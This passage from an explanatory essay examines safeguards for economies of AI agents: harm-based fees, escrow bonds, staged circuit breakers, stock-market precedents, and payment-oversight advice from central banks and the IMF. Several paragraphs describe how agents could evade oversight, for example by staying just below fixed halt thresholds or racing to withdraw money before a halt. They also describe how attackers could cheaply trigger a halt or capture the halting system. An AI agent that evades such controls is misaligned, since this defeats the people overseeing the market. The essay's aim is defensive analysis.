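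The proposal also includes a charge that rises with the harm an agent does to others. If an agent adds text that is 95% redundant to a shared database, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate, so the agent would pay a high fee. An agent that adds new and verifiable information would pay little. The system would need a reliable way to tell redundant text from new information, and redundant copies are sometimes useful.

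Bonds work more like the collateral in the Agentic Risk Standard. An agent must lock money in escrow before it can accept a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, software automatically pays the bond to the victim or into an insurance pool.

Like a buffer held by each agent, an agent's bond remains available when many agents fail at once, but it covers only misconduct. If an operator defaulted because a customer failed to pay it, without malice or negligence, its creditors would have no claim on the bond.

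The proposal depends on the overseer's verdict. Tomašev and colleagues rely on several layers of defence and note that these are robust if they mostly fail for different reasons. That would be less likely if the overseer ran on the same language model as the agents it judges.

### A halt in stages

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. *Distributional AGI Safety* lists things to measure, including sudden growth in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The first response is local, such as higher charges or a speed limit for particular agents or one part of the market. The final response is a pause in all non-essential activity.

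The paper gives no thresholds, so the numbers in this table are invented. The table also adds a stop for a single submarket between the slowdown and the full pause.

| Stage | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent places more than 20 orders in a minute | It may place at most 10 a minute |
| 2 | Orders in a submarket stay over 25% above normal for five minutes | Nobody can place new orders there |
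| 3 | Two submarkets have stopped | All non-essential activity pauses |

Suppose 1,000 agents buy data in one submarket and normally place two orders a minute each. A faulty update makes 100 of them place 60 orders a minute, at 50 cents per order. They waste $3,000 a minute, or $90,000 in the half hour it takes people to find the fault.

With the circuit breaker, stage 1 takes effect after one minute and reduces the waste to $500 a minute. The submarket still receives 2,800 orders a minute instead of the usual 2,000, so stage 2 stops new orders four minutes later. The total waste is $5,000.

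By then the faulty agents have placed 10,000 orders, and the sellers may have hired other agents to fill them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to be able to trace and stop work that an agent has passed on to others. Full trading resumes once someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

While the submarket is closed for 25 minutes, the 900 healthy agents would normally have placed 45,000 orders. If they send all of these at once when it reopens, they will trigger the halt again, so the market has to release the backlog gradually.

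Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market comes closest to testing automatic halts with language-model agents. Freezing orders after a sharp fall prevented most of the drop that a false headline would have caused. A halt is harder to justify when a surge in demand reflects real need, for example when customers of a failed cloud provider all need servers elsewhere.

### What happened in stock markets

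*Virtual Agent Economies* warns of events like the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. The joint report by the two US market regulators traced the start of the crash to a program that one investor was using to sell $4.1 billion of stock index futures. Fast automated traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other.

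The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system helped by halting trading in the futures for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to rise. But the halt did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those before the crash. The circuit breaker for the whole stock market never triggered, because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall.

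China's breaker did the opposite. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in a major share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Prices reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. On both days, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening. Traders who expected the market to close had a reason to sell while they could. Chinese shares were also under pressure for other reasons, so the breaker does not explain the whole fall.

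Economists call this rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Subrahmanyam used a theoretical model to show that traders may place their orders earlier if they fear a halt. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found in another model that a circuit breaker makes prices more likely to reach the threshold once they are close to it.

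Evidence from real markets is mixed, and much of it concerns price limits on individual shares. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that Taiwanese shares accelerated towards their upper limits, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards their lower limits. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggers a short auction instead of a long stop. Short interruptions may give traders less reason to rush.

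### Agents that can see the threshold

An agent that expects a halt has a reason to withdraw its money or cancel its orders beforehand. Agents could do this faster than people, and the simulated bank runs suggest that some language models would. Tomašev and colleagues also expect capable agents to stay just below any fixed threshold. In the invented example, a faulty or malicious agent that places exactly 20 orders a minute never triggers the speed limit.

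Google DeepMind proposes changing the thresholds and keeping them secret, as auditors do with some of their checks. This makes evasion harder, but it also prevents honest operators from planning for a halt. They would have to keep more cash in reserve because they wouldn't know when incoming payments might stop. Attackers might still discover the thresholds by testing them with cheap agents.

Attackers could also cause a halt on purpose. To close the example's submarket, an attacker would need just over 500 extra orders a minute for five minutes. Twenty-six agents could place them at no more than 20 a minute each. At one cent an order, the attack would cost about $25. Counting the value of orders instead of their number would make it more expensive, as would combining the orders of all agents with the same owner. Combining orders by owner requires reliable identities, and *Distributional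 AGI Safety* would require every agent to register its legal owner before entering the market.

### Debts that fall due during a halt

Stopping payments can cause the defaults that a halt is supposed to prevent. After the three agents in the earlier example cancel their $50 loop, A has $55, B has $25 and C has $5. A owes B $10 and C $40, B owes C $30, and C owes the supplier $60. All the debts are due at noon, and no agent has made a mistake.

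At 11:55, a false alarm triggers a halt that lasts an hour. The supplier is outside the market and still expects its money at noon.

| What the halt stops | Agents that miss a payment | Supplier receives at noon |
|---|---|---|
| New orders only | None | $60 |
| All payments by A | A, B, C | $30 |
| All payments between agents | A, B, C | $5 |

Even the local freeze makes every agent miss a payment. Without A's money, B can pay C only $25, so C has only $30 of the $60 it owes the supplier. All the missing money is still in the agents' wallets, so the supplier would be paid in full if it waited an hour. But the supplier may have bills of its own, and its contract may treat late payment as a default.

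In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe a milder form of this problem. They recommend human approval for large or risky payments but warn, citing the Bank of England, that the delay could leave other parties short of cash and make hedges less effective.

A halt could avoid most of the damage by stopping new orders while letting agents pay existing debts. The pause in *Distributional AGI Safety* covers only "non-essential" activity, so it would allow this if the market counts debts already due as essential. A compromised agent could then pay only creditors already on record. An attacker might record false debts in advance, so the market would still need to check large or recent ones.

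Where payments have to stop, the market could postpone every deadline by the length of the halt. That works between agents but does not bind outside creditors. Margin also went unpaid when Hong Kong closed its markets in 1987. Alternatively, C could cover the hour with a $55 loan, if a lender were confident that A and B could pay when the halt ended.

### What central banks and the IMF advise

Official advice in 2026 concentrated on checking each payment before it happens. Davidovic and Tourpe, whose note gives their own views and not the IMF's, divide a payment into three layers:

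1. An AI agent interprets what its user wants and proposes a payment.
2. Separate software checks the proposal against fixed rules, such as the user's signed mandate, spending limits and sanctions lists. It approves the payment, rejects it or returns it to the agent.
3. A payment system carries out the approved instruction without changing or reinterpreting it.

Davidovic and Tourpe let AI supply warnings, for example about fraud, but leave the decision to authorise a payment to fixed rules. These rules check a language model's unpredictable choices before they lead to a payment that may be impossible to reverse. In Google DeepMind's proposals, by contrast, AI systems do much of the overseeing.

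Fixed rules cannot detect a bad purchase that is within the limits. A's $45 mistake would pass if its mandate allowed purchases of up to $100. Approving each payment separately also does not prevent many valid payments from doing damage together. South Korea's Financial Security Institute warned in November that agents reacting to the same condition could overload payment networks and suddenly increase the need for cash, as 이 (2026) reported in *AI 동시 결제에 금융망 과부하 우려…유동성 압박 가능성*. Checks on individual payments therefore do not replace a circuit breaker for the whole market.

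The institute recommends checking an agent's identity and authority at every transaction, requiring human approval for large payments, and adding a "kill switch" to hold a payment or withdraw an agent's permission to pay. Singapore's central bank also wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before money moves, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026).

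Davidovic and Tourpe also support kill switches, but more cautiously. Kill switches in stock trading rely on regulated firms and central control, whereas an agent may operate across several platforms that no single authority can stop. A single switch could also fail or let an attacker shut down the market. They therefore recommend spreading control among several parties, responding in stages, and keeping each stop as local as possible. Their approach resembles the tiered halt in *Distributional AGI Safety*, although even a local stop can spread missed payments, as in the three-agent example.

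The Bundesbank calls for clear rules on how payment systems should handle decisions based on probability, and for infrastructure that lets different systems work together. *Virtual Agent Economies* also calls for common standards, so that no company can lock agents into its own platform. Such standards make it easier for agents to trade across platforms, but they also give failures more ways to spread from one platform to another. A market could reduce this risk by using a common payment format while still limiting credit and messages at each platform's boundary.

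Someone would have to manage those boundaries and decide when to stop trading. The Bundesbank is concerned about Europe's dependence on foreign providers and asks who will control the layers where agents make decisions and access payments. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger in their own proposal, because whoever captured the central registry and the halting system could disable the safeguards or use them against others.
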